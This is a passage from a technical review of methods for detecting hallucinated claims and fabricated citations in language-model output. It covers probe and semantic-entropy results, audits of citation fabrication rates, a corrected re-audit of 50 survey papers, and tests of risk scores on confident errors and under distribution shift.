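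With Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, the probe found 72% of the unsupported ones and semantic entropy found 39%. Some of the extra items may be inventions that the model repeats, though the study doesn't count those separately. The labels were also imperfect, since in a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged items.

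If the probe's rates carried over to the 400-claim report, it would flag about 17 of the 24 errors along with 38 correct claims. The other seven would stay below the threshold. Obeso and colleagues note that their method is less suited to false relationships between real things, because these may contain no single invented item to detect. A chimeric reference that joins a real method, real researchers and a real conference could therefore go undetected.

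A model can also repeat a false reference that it did not invent. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that lead to no publication and exist only because other papers cite them. A model that retrieves one of these entries may cite it consistently, so signals based on the model's uncertainty would be little help in catching it.

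A risk score for references can be computed without using the model's confidence. Naser trained a classifier on the text of the references alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name. Its average AUROC was 0.834 on references from models it had not seen in training. "Et al." appeared in 5% of the unmatched references and 22% of the matched ones. Such a score could flag a reference that the model repeats every time, but it would still only rank references for checking.

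### The re-audit of 50 survey papers

İlter's work also shows that audits can be wrong. The first version, published in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models led to no identifiable source. İlter called these "phantom" citations and took them as evidence that fabrication was widespread. After a reader asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter re-examined the data, withdrew the result and published a corrected version in November 2026.

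Most of the phantom citations came from the way the program read the papers. It extracted references from PDF text, where spaces between words sometimes disappear. When a DOI ran into the web address after it, the program treated the whole string as one identifier, failed to find it and recorded a broken link. Of the 154 citations recorded as broken links, 116 had extra text attached. Other phantom citations were fragments of tables and captions that the program had mistaken for references.

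The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained about a third of the references, so the published rate described only 34 papers. Nobody could reproduce the rates for individual papers from the stored data, and a trend that supposedly covered 16 months covered only four and a half.

For the second version, İlter read 9,281 references from the bibliographies in the papers' source files. A program looked up each reference by its DOI or arXiv identifier and, if that did not confirm it, searched two large indexes. It counted a reference as verified if the title was at least 85% similar to the one on record. The program verified 8,645 references and found another 41 that cited real works with a faulty identifier. İlter set aside 269 that were not scholarly works or that the program could not check. The remaining 326 went through a second search that compared authors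 and then a manual review.

The review found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, a rate of 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Nine were chimeric, and İlter could not trace the other four to any publication. Eleven of the 13 came from two papers. The table shows how many of the 13 each flagging method would have found.

| Flagged references | Number flagged | Known fabrications among them |
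|---|---|---|
| "Phantoms" in version 1 | 939 | 0 |
| Version 2, first pass: title not found, or identifier belongs to another work | 49 | 5 |
| Version 2, second pass: similar title, different authors | 67 | 4 |
| Version 2: everything sent to manual review | 326 | 13 |

The first version of the program flagged 939 citations and found none of the 13 fabrications, nine of which were in papers it had failed to read. The second version's first pass would have missed eight of the fabrications if İlter had reviewed only its suspect categories. Those eight had titles similar enough to real ones that the program classed them as partial matches, which look like small discrepancies. Comparing authors automatically did not work much better, because some titles had changed so much that the search no longer led to the real paper.

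The 0.14% rate is accurate only if none of the 8,645 references that the program verified is false, and İlter reports no manual check of any of them. The program verified them by title and compared authors only for the other 326, so a reference with a real title and invented authors, like the one to *Conversing with Copilot*, would have passed.

The two chimeric references with correct arXiv identifiers reached the manual review because their altered titles did not match the originals closely enough. If they had kept the original titles, they would have counted as verified despite their invented authors. If 0.5% of the verified references were false, there would be 43 more fabrications and the overall rate would be about 0.6%, more than four times the published figure. Checking a random sample of the verified references would have given an estimate of how many were false.

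The manual review also had limits. An AI assistant helped to prepare the verdicts, İlter searched individually for only 46 of the 326 references, and nobody checked the verdicts independently. The new rate is therefore best read as the share of references İlter could show to be false. The original 17.0% is still too high, because 652 of the 939 references labeled phantoms turned out to match the works they cited.

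### How common fabricated citations are in print

Large studies of published papers and preprints report rates of fabricated citations from about one reference in 24,000 to about one in 52. The studies differ partly in subject and date, but mostly in what they count.

*Fabricated citations*, an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), gives the lowest figure. It covered 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and held in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. It checked the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. A program compared each reference with the record for its identifier, and counted a mismatched reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in any of four databases.

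Researchers using a program to detect fabricated references found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In a blind check of 500 entries, 91% of the references the program called fabricated really were. The check did not estimate how many fabrications the program missed.

Zhao and colleagues checked the titles of 111 million references against publication databases and measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. They estimate that 146,932 fabricated citations entered these collections in 2025, but their method does not identify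 which references are fabricated.

Both studies cover PubMed Central, so their results there can be compared. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, around a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%. The difference is probably due in part to the *Lancet* audit leaving out invented references that had no PubMed identifier. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured would include those references, but it would also include real works that became harder to match because of other changes since 2022.

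Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, counted papers instead of references. They searched for the titles cited in 17,842 papers from six language-processing conferences, including ACL and EMNLP, and checked the unmatched ones by hand. They stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabrication in it. They found 20 affected papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). If each of the 275 had contained only one fabrication, about 0.06% of references in the 2025 papers would be fabricated, a much lower rate than the 2.59% of papers affected.

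| Study | What it counted | Share of references | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, *Lancet* audit | Mismatched references whose titles were in none of four databases, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.004% | 0.11% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rise in unmatched titles, August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% | Not comparable |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers with a fabrication confirmed by hand, 2025 | At least 0.06% | 2.59% |
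| İlter | References judged fabricated in manual review, September 2025 to January 2026 | 0.14% | 8% |

Four of the 50 papers in İlter's corpus contain a fabricated reference, the highest share in the table, even though only 0.14% of the corpus's references were fabricated. The papers are surveys with about 186 references each, and one fabrication is enough for a paper to count. A sample of 50 is also too small to give a precise share.

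All four studies rely on titles to identify suspicious or false references, so they can miss references that pair a real title with invented authors, and the true rates may be higher. None of the studies proves that a language model caused any particular fabrication. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, notes that the *Lancet* audit also found patterns consistent with paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts.

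These rates describe papers that people chose to post or publish, so they are a poor guide to a report straight from an AI system. A reviewer of such a report should expect something closer to the rates for models' own output, which are 35.3% for recent models without search and 3% to 13% for web addresses from systems with search.

Human review often fails to remove fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained. AI-generated errors have also reached the courts. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a US judge sanctioned New York lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Zhao and colleagues cite a more recent example, an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said that AI hallucinations had created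 errors in a court filing.

### Checking a citation

A reviewer should check first whether the source exists, then whether every field in the citation matches it, and then whether it supports the claim. This order saves time, because looking up a source is much quicker than reading it.

The check should start from the reference as its author wrote it. Text copied from a PDF can create false alarms, as İlter found, and so can publishers' databases. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the database was wrong.

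To check whether the source exists, the reviewer should search for its title and follow its identifier, since either can be right when the other is wrong. The reviewer should also open the source itself, because a Google Scholar entry may come only from citations in other papers. The reviewer can then record one of four results.

| Result | Meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | A search failed, a site blocked access, or nobody looked | Try another route, and report the reference as unchecked if that fails |
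| Not found | Every search finished without finding the work | Search by hand, including for reports and theses that indexes often omit |
| Found, fields conflict | A similar work exists, but some details differ | Decide whether this is a slip or a chimeric reference |
| Found, fields match | The work exists as cited | Read it to see whether it supports the claim |

Reviewers can easily confuse "not found" with "not checked" and conclude that real sources are fake. Rao and colleagues wrote a program that reports a web address as probably invented only if the page is missing and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy of it. If the program gets an unclear response, it labels the address unknown. When the researchers opened 600 of these unknown addresses in a real browser, 89% led to live pages or to pages that merely blocked automated visits.

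Even "not found" is weak evidence of fabrication. In İlter's second search, 138 references were "not found", and only seven of them were fabricated. Most of the others were real papers, web pages or reports. Several missing references in one document are much stronger evidence. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in only 5% of the papers with one unmatched reference, but in 77% of those with four or more.

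Automatic tools are useful for a first pass. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the faulty ones. The test was small, but it suggests that a person needs to check whatever these tools flag, and that a clean result from some of them is weak evidence that a reference is sound.

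After finding the source, the reviewer compares the title, all the authors, the year, the venue and the identifier with the publisher's record. Some differences are ordinary mistakes. Missing authors were by far the most common author error that Denny and colleagues found, and a real work with a mistyped year needs only a correction. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if they could find no such paper, or found a similar one but could not match at least two important fields to any reliable source. Denny and colleagues had a second person repeat the search and required evidence that some of the information was false. Such rules are sensible when an accusation of fabrication could harm someone.

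The last question, whether the source supports the claim, takes the most work to answer, and none of the prevalence studies above measured how often sources fail this test. Zhao and colleagues believe that real sources cited for things they don't show are more common than invented ones, and harder to detect. The reviewer has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, including any numbers and qualifications. In the 400-claim report, a program could look up every reference regardless of its risk score. The reviewer could then examine the references the program couldn't confirm, and keep most of the 80 checks for reading sources.

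## Testing a risk score on confident errors

A reviewer can test whether a risk score detects confident errors by running it on claims that people have already checked. Most published tests give one AUROC for all errors. A more useful test separates confident errors from hesitant ones (wrong claims the model was unsure about) and counts how many of each the reviewer would find with the checks available.

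### How to run the test

1. Draw a random sample of claims from the kind of output under review, and have someone check all of them without seeing their risk scores.
2. Divide the wrong claims into confident and hesitant ones by a rule chosen beforehand. For example, an error might count as confident if the model gives the same answer eight times out of eight.
3. Compute the AUROC for each group of errors against all the right claims.
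4. Rank the whole sample by risk score, draw the line at the planned budget, and count the share of each group above it.

The rule in step 2 should use a different signal from the score being tested. If a reviewer called an error confident whenever its risk score was low, the score would miss every confident error by definition. The benchmark for step 4 is the share of claims checked. Checking a random 20% of the claims finds 20% of each group on average, so a score that finds less than 20% of the confident errors in the same number of checks is worse than chance on them.

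Suppose the sample has 1,000 claims, including 45 hesitant errors and 15 confident errors. The reviewer can check 20% of the claims and compares two risk scores.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all 60 errors | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| AUROC, hesitant errors | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, confident errors | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Hesitant errors among the 200 riskiest claims | 42 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Confident errors among the 200 riskiest claims | 1 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
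| Errors left unflagged | 17 | 26 |

The overall AUROC is the average of the two group AUROCs, weighted by the number of errors in each group. Only a quarter of the errors here are confident, so they have little effect on the overall AUROC. A score that ranked the confident errors no better than chance could still reach 0.875 by ranking the hesitant ones perfectly.

Score A is still the better choice if ranking is the only check, because it leaves fewer errors unfound. But 14 of its 17 missed errors are confident, and they rank slightly below the typical correct claim. A reviewer checking further down the list would find them slowly, and so would need another way to look for them.

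*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves a general version of this problem. Whenever an evaluation averages several measures of quality, one system can beat another on the average while doing worse on the measure that matters most. Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each critical measure before seeing the results. A reviewer could similarly require that checking by risk score finds some minimum share of confident errors at the planned budget.

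The sample has to be large because confident errors are rare in most output. The 400-claim report contains nine unflagged errors, or 2.25% of its claims. At that rate, collecting 30 confident errors would take about 1,300 claims, so a reviewer would have to pool several earlier reports. Even with 30 errors, the estimated detection rate would be imprecise. If a score found nine of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 48%.

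Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade but poor for testing a risk score. Althoubi points out that a model sometimes guesses the right option, and no signal from the model can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, and Althoubi estimates that 53% of those right answers were lucky guesses. The highest AUROC any score could reach was therefore about 0.735. Agreement among repeated answers reached 0.605, which is a better result when compared with that maximum than with a perfect 1.

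### Self-consistent errors

The most direct evidence on confident errors comes from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*. When a model's most likely answer to a question was wrong, they drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 12B on trivia and science questions. For each model and subject, they built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent errors and another whose wrong answers were all inconsistent errors. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so a probe had as many examples to learn from in one as in the other. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations of model and subject.

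| Risk score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other subject | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same subject | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same-subject probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

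The sharp drop in semantic entropy's AUROC follows almost directly from the definition. An error with zero entropy ties with right answers that also have zero entropy and ranks below all the others, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers with zero entropy. If that share is 90%, the AUROC is 0.45, close to most of the measured values.

The other rows are more informative, because those scores don't measure agreement. Token probability did little better than guessing on self-consistent errors. Probes lost the least, between 0.06 and 0.14 when trained and tested on the same subject, compared with 0.33 to 0.47 for semantic entropy. A model's activations therefore contain some information about whether a repeated answer is true. But the probes in the right-hand column were trained on sets in which every error was self-consistent, so a reviewer who trains a probe on an ordinary mixture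 of errors may get a weaker result.

Tan and colleagues then added a second model, which they call a verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe predicts from its activations whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

They chose the weight λ on separate validation data. The verifier only reads the answer, which takes much less compute than writing its own answers. The method depends on the two models making different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

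Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 for probes trained on the same subject and by 0.05 to 0.10 for probes trained on the other subject. Larger verifiers helped more. On Qwen2.5 7B's science answers, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. When the verifier was Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's own activations added nothing. Much of the gain from a large verifier may therefore come from the extra knowledge it encodes.

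Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with one billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors, so a score's overall recall can fall after an upgrade to a larger model even if it detects each kind as well as before. The nine models are old, so the trend may not hold for current systems. The study sampled answers with fairly low randomness, which makes repeated answers more alike and probably increases the number of errors that count as self-consistent.

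### Wrong answers with high agreement

*Too Consistent to Detect* required all the answers to agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* used a looser measure, the share of 50 answers that matched the most common one. In that study, 53 people ran GPT-4.1-family models with their own prompts. It covers 265,000 answers to GPQA-Diamond science questions and AIME mathematics problems, and each entry in the data is one person's 50 answers to one question under one set-up.

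On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of entries, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those (95% interval 40% to 56%). Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all entries, which implies that about 71% of the errors had at least 80% agreement. A reviewer who checked only the other 23% of entries would find about 29% of the errors, not much more than the 23% expected from a random check of the same size.

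Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In the same comparison, 62% of its entries reached 80% agreement, and 36% of those were wrong. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's. When GPT-4.1-mini was prompted to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement entries were wrong.

A small follow-up tested three Claude models on 48 questions, with ten answers to each, and found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rates were 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

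The 48% figure is not a reliable estimate for ordinary reports, because GPQA questions are unusually hard. The doubtful answer keys and option-order effects mentioned earlier also affect it. The 53 people were students on one course who may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. A later run with a recorded version of GPT-4.1 did reproduce the high agreement, at 81% of 48 questions, with the same accuracy as GPT-4.1-mini.

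Agreement can work well on other material. On a set of mathematics problems with open answers, Althoubi found that agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning on and 0.952 with it off. A reviewer can't tell from a method's name how well it will work, and needs to test it on claims like those in the report.

### Confident errors found at a fixed budget

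*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports the share of errors found at a given review budget, which is the figure a reviewer needs. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered about 6,100 questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. Most required a calculation, such as a growth rate. Wang called an answer confident if eight repeated answers all matched it. Confident but wrong answers made up 19% of all answers for Qwen, 14% for Gemma and 5% for Llama.

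Wang compared two probes with two scores based on the model's output. One score was P(True), and the other was a trained combination of P(True) and three measures of token probability. One probe read the model's activations just before the answer began, and the other read them during the answer. The table shows the share of errors a reviewer would find by checking the 20% of answers that each method rated riskiest.

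| Risk score | Qwen: all errors | Qwen: confident | Llama: all errors | Llama: confident | Gemma: all errors | Gemma: confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 37% | 23% | 36% | 7% | 32% | 22% |
| Output combination | 38% | 25% | 38% | 11% | 38% | 22% |
| Probe before the answer | 38% | 38% | 33% | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| Probe during the answer | 45% | 40% | 38% | 26% | 44% | 33% |

The output scores found 7% to 25% of the confident errors and the probes found 26% to 40%, so even the best result left 60% unread. The results for Llama show most clearly why confident errors need separate figures. The output combination and the probe that read the answer each found 38% of all Llama's errors. On confident errors, the probe found 26% and the combination found 11%, barely half of what a random check would find.

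Two of Wang's precautions are worth copying. Wang kept all questions about the same filing in the same part of the data, because a probe trained on one question about a filing can appear better than it is when tested on another. This leakage raised AUROCs by as much as 0.03. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights. That probe reached an AUROC of 0.625, presumably by picking up surface features of the text, so 0.625 is a fairer baseline for these probes than 0.5. Among confident answers to the analysts' questions, the real probes reached 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single output score.

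The advantage was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs. It was less certain on a second set of financial questions, which had only 44 to 74 confident errors per model. Probes trained on one set did worse on the other.

In Park and colleagues' benchmark of deliberate errors, extra checks found far more errors when answers were ranked by agreement with the sources than when they were ranked by self-confidence. With 40% of the answers reviewed, ranking by agreement found 72.6% of the errors, while ranking by self-confidence found 41%, almost exactly what a random check would find.

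Park and colleagues also argue that the riskiest claims are not always the best ones to check. They define the value of a review as the estimated risk, times how easily the error could be corrected, times how much harm it would do, divided by the cost of checking. At a 20% budget, ranking by this value found about as many errors as ranking by risk alone. But about 102 of the errors it found had a correction that followed directly from the evidence, compared with 43 of those found by risk alone.

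This gain came with worse detection of one kind of error. In one run, ranking by value found 56 of the 60 altered numbers but none of the 60 claims that overstated the scope of a source. The researchers set the values for harm and ease of correction by hand, so another reviewer's choices could give a different result. A reviewer who uses such a ranking should therefore report recall for each kind of error, as well as for confident and hesitant errors.

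### A case where ranking works well

Confidence can also produce a review list made up almost entirely of errors. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four language models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-27B) extract facts from documents to build a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact links two things, such as a person and a birthplace. For two of the models, they compared several rankings at a 10% review budget. One ranking used only the model's stated confidence, and another used a score trained on labelled facts with 86 features, including token probabilities.

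| | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the audit | 8,696 | 8,440 |
| Wrong facts | 5,039 (58%) | 5,850 (69%) |
| Facts flagged | 869 | 844 |
| Wrong among those flagged by the trained score | 859 (98.8%) | 831 (98.5%) |
| Wrong among those flagged by stated confidence | 791 (91%) | 808 (96%) |
| Share of all errors found by the trained score | 17% | 14% |
| Error rate among the facts it left unflagged | 53% | 66% |

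A reviewer using the trained score would have checked only ten correct facts from Qwen and 13 from GPT-4.1. This is an excellent result, but most of the facts were wrong, so even a random list would have been 58% or 69% errors, depending on the model. In the 400-claim report, checking 10% of the claims means checking 40, and only 24 claims are wrong, so at most 60% of the checks could find an error with any score.

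Precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, shows how many checks are wasted but little about how many errors are missed. The lists in which 98% of the claims were wrong still omitted more than four-fifths of the errors. Lin and colleagues did not separate confident errors from the rest, so their study doesn't show how many of the omitted errors were confident. Some of the facts counted as wrong may also be true ones that the benchmark's annotators left out.

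Lin and colleagues offer a simple way to tell whether a review needs a better score or more checks. A perfect ranking would find either every error or one error per check, whichever is fewer. Subtracting the errors already found gives the most that a better ranking could still find. For the two graphs, the differences are 10 and 13, so only more checks would help much. For the 400-claim report, the difference is 24 − 15 = 9, so a perfect ranking would find all nine missed errors within the same 80 checks.

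The calculation also shows why a higher AUROC may make no practical difference. For GPT-4.1's facts, adding a second model's verdict to the trained features raised the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.930. At the 10% budget, adding the verdict removed only eight more errors, which could be chance, but at 30% it removed 71 more.

### Current frontier models

Most of the models above are small or old, and there is less 2026 evidence on frontier models. Sánchez tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini-3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse-Spark 1.2 on 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. In the harder condition, the folder also contained irrelevant documents. The models gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. Provisionally correcting for right answers that the grading program had marked wrong lowered the share to about 50%.

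Two of the models differed sharply in how useful their stated confidence would be for triage. The counts below come from the harder condition and the original grading. They exclude four wrong answers for which Fable 5 gave no confidence number.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with stated confidence | 118 | 123 |
| Wrong answers among them | 23 | 26 |
| Answers below 90 | 37 | 5 |
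| Wrong answers below 90 | 14 | 4 |

A reviewer who checked every answer below 90 would find 14 of Fable 5's 23 errors and only four of GPT-5.6-sol's 26.

Stated confidence can even be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to judge a writer's age from the writing. For five of the six, confidence either had no relation to being right or was higher for wrong answers. With the Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok models, having a person check the least confident answers would have directed checks away from the errors. This is one narrow task, on which the models tended to mistake a style of writing for a sign of age.

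Other results are more encouraging. Khaitan and colleagues found a useful ranking of geometry conjectures, and their test was hard because ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had already excluded the problems it estimated it had less than an even chance of settling.

*ConfidenceBench* found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, and that more reasoning effort generally helped GPT-5. The paper used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so a reviewer would have done better to ignore Flash-Lite's stated confidence. Even models with similar names can therefore need separate tests.

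When a model states nearly the same confidence for every answer, repeating the question may give a better ranking of its answers by risk. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on Apple devices and states an average confidence of about 99%. Agreement among five answers had a higher AUROC than the best score from a single answer, by 0.194 on factual questions and 0.108 on mathematical reasoning.

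### When a check is worth its cost

A budget limits how many claims a reviewer can check, but some claims may not be worth checking even when there is time. Lonkar gives a rule for deciding. Let *q* be the probability that a claim is right, *L* the loss if a wrong claim goes out, *c* the cost of a check, and *r* the probability that the claim is still wrong after the check. Accepting the claim unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*. Checking it has an expected cost of *c* + *rL*. Checking is cheaper when

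*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose a check costs $10, an error costs $500, and 5% of claims are still wrong after a check. The threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93, so a claim is worth checking if it is less than 93% likely to be right. If an error costs $100, the threshold falls to 0.85. The threshold therefore varies within a report, and a dosage can be worth checking at a level of confidence high enough to leave a minor date unchecked.

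The rule works only if *q* is the real probability. In the harder condition of Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in them averaged 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right. The table applies the $10 cost of a check and the $500 cost of an error to a typical answer from this group.

| | Using stated confidence | Using measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
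| Probability of being right | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Expected cost of accepting | $8 | $93 |
| Expected cost of checking | $35 | $35 |
| Decision | Accept | Check |

A reviewer who trusted the stated confidence would accept all 118 answers, including 22 wrong ones, and lose an average of $58 more per answer than if they had checked them. The grading program's mistakes make the measured accuracy somewhat too low, but the true accuracy would have to be above 93% for accepting the answers to be the right decision.

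Lonkar's formula has one odd feature. It treats *r* as the same for every claim, so with *r* at 5%, checking a claim that is 99% likely to be right would make it worse. It may be more realistic to assume that a reviewer misses a fixed share *m* of errors and leaves right claims alone. A check is then worthwhile when

*q* < 1 − *c* / ((1 − *m*)*L*)

If the reviewer misses 10% of errors, the threshold in the example rises to 97.8%. The stated 98.4% is still above it, so the overconfident score leads to the same mistake.

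A reviewer can correct for overconfidence by replacing the stated confidence with the accuracy measured in a test sample, here 81.4% for any answer rated 90 or above. This fixes the decision about the group as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the 118 answers to check first.

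## Risk scores on unfamiliar text

Testing a risk score on a sample shows how it performs on similar text, but the result may not hold on other text. Distribution shift is a difference between the text used to build or tune a score and the text a reviewer applies it to. It can result from a new subject, a new type of document, longer prompts or a change of model.

A score can fail on new text in three ways.

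| Failure | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking breaks | Wrong claims no longer tend to get higher risk scores than right ones, so the AUROC falls towards 0.5 | A different score, or retraining on the new text |
| The threshold slips | The order of the claims is still good, but a score of 50% no longer means a 50% risk | A new threshold |
| The score learned a stand-in for error | The score follows something that went with errors in the old text, such as the type of document | A test within each type of document, then usually a different score |

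A stand-in for error is the hardest of these problems to notice, because the score looks good as long as the stand-in correlates with the errors. A shifted threshold does the least harm to a reviewer who always checks the 80 riskiest claims, whatever their scores. It matters when the reviewer uses the scores to decide how many claims to check.

### Overconfidence far from the training data

Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before large language models became common. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a common type, can make predictions with almost total confidence on inputs unlike anything in their training data. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from it divides the possible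 inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for each class is a linear function of the input.

The proof takes almost any input and multiplies it by a growing number α. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. Each class's score then changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the class with the highest rate pulls ahead by an ever larger margin. With two classes, the network's confidence is

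confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

If the margin equals α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5. The only exceptions are regions where two classes have exactly the same rates, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. At least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. Language models read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the theorem does not directly apply to them either, but a logistic-regression probe has a similar weakness. Its output approaches 0 or 1 as the activations move further along the direction it has learned, even if none of its training examples lay that far out.

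In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks stay calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy, when the data shift. One method they tested was temperature scaling, which divides a network's output scores by a single number chosen to calibrate it on held-out data. On small photographs distorted in 80 ways, such as by adding blur, the median gap between confidence and accuracy with this method was about 5 percentage points, but for a quarter of the distortions it was at least 18. Averaging ten separately trained networks reduced that 18 to 11. On ad-click data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction.

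### A rule that only recognised the task

A detector can also learn the wrong thing on its original dataset. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that use a model's activations to predict whether its answer contains a hallucination. Here, a hallucination mostly means something the supplied source does not support. Their main dataset was RAGTruth, in which people marked the hallucinations in answers from six language models. The models answered questions from passages, summarised news, and described businesses from structured data.

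Error rates differed greatly between the tasks. The published results imply these counts for the 450 test answers from LLaMA-2 7B.

| Task | Answers | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a business | 150 | 123 (82%) |
| Answering questions | 150 | 52 (35%) |
| Summarising news | 150 | 51 (34%) |

Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and passes 197 of the 224 answers without hallucinations (87.9%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of those two rates, here 0.712. The next table compares the rule with leading detectors. SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe are trained classifiers, while ReDeEP estimates how much an answer relies on the source and how much on what the model learned in training.

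| Method | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Task-type rule | 0.712 | 0.809 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 | 0.809 |
| ReDeEP, scored by token | 0.733 | 0.818 |
| ReDeEP, scored by chunk of text | 0.746 | 0.824 |

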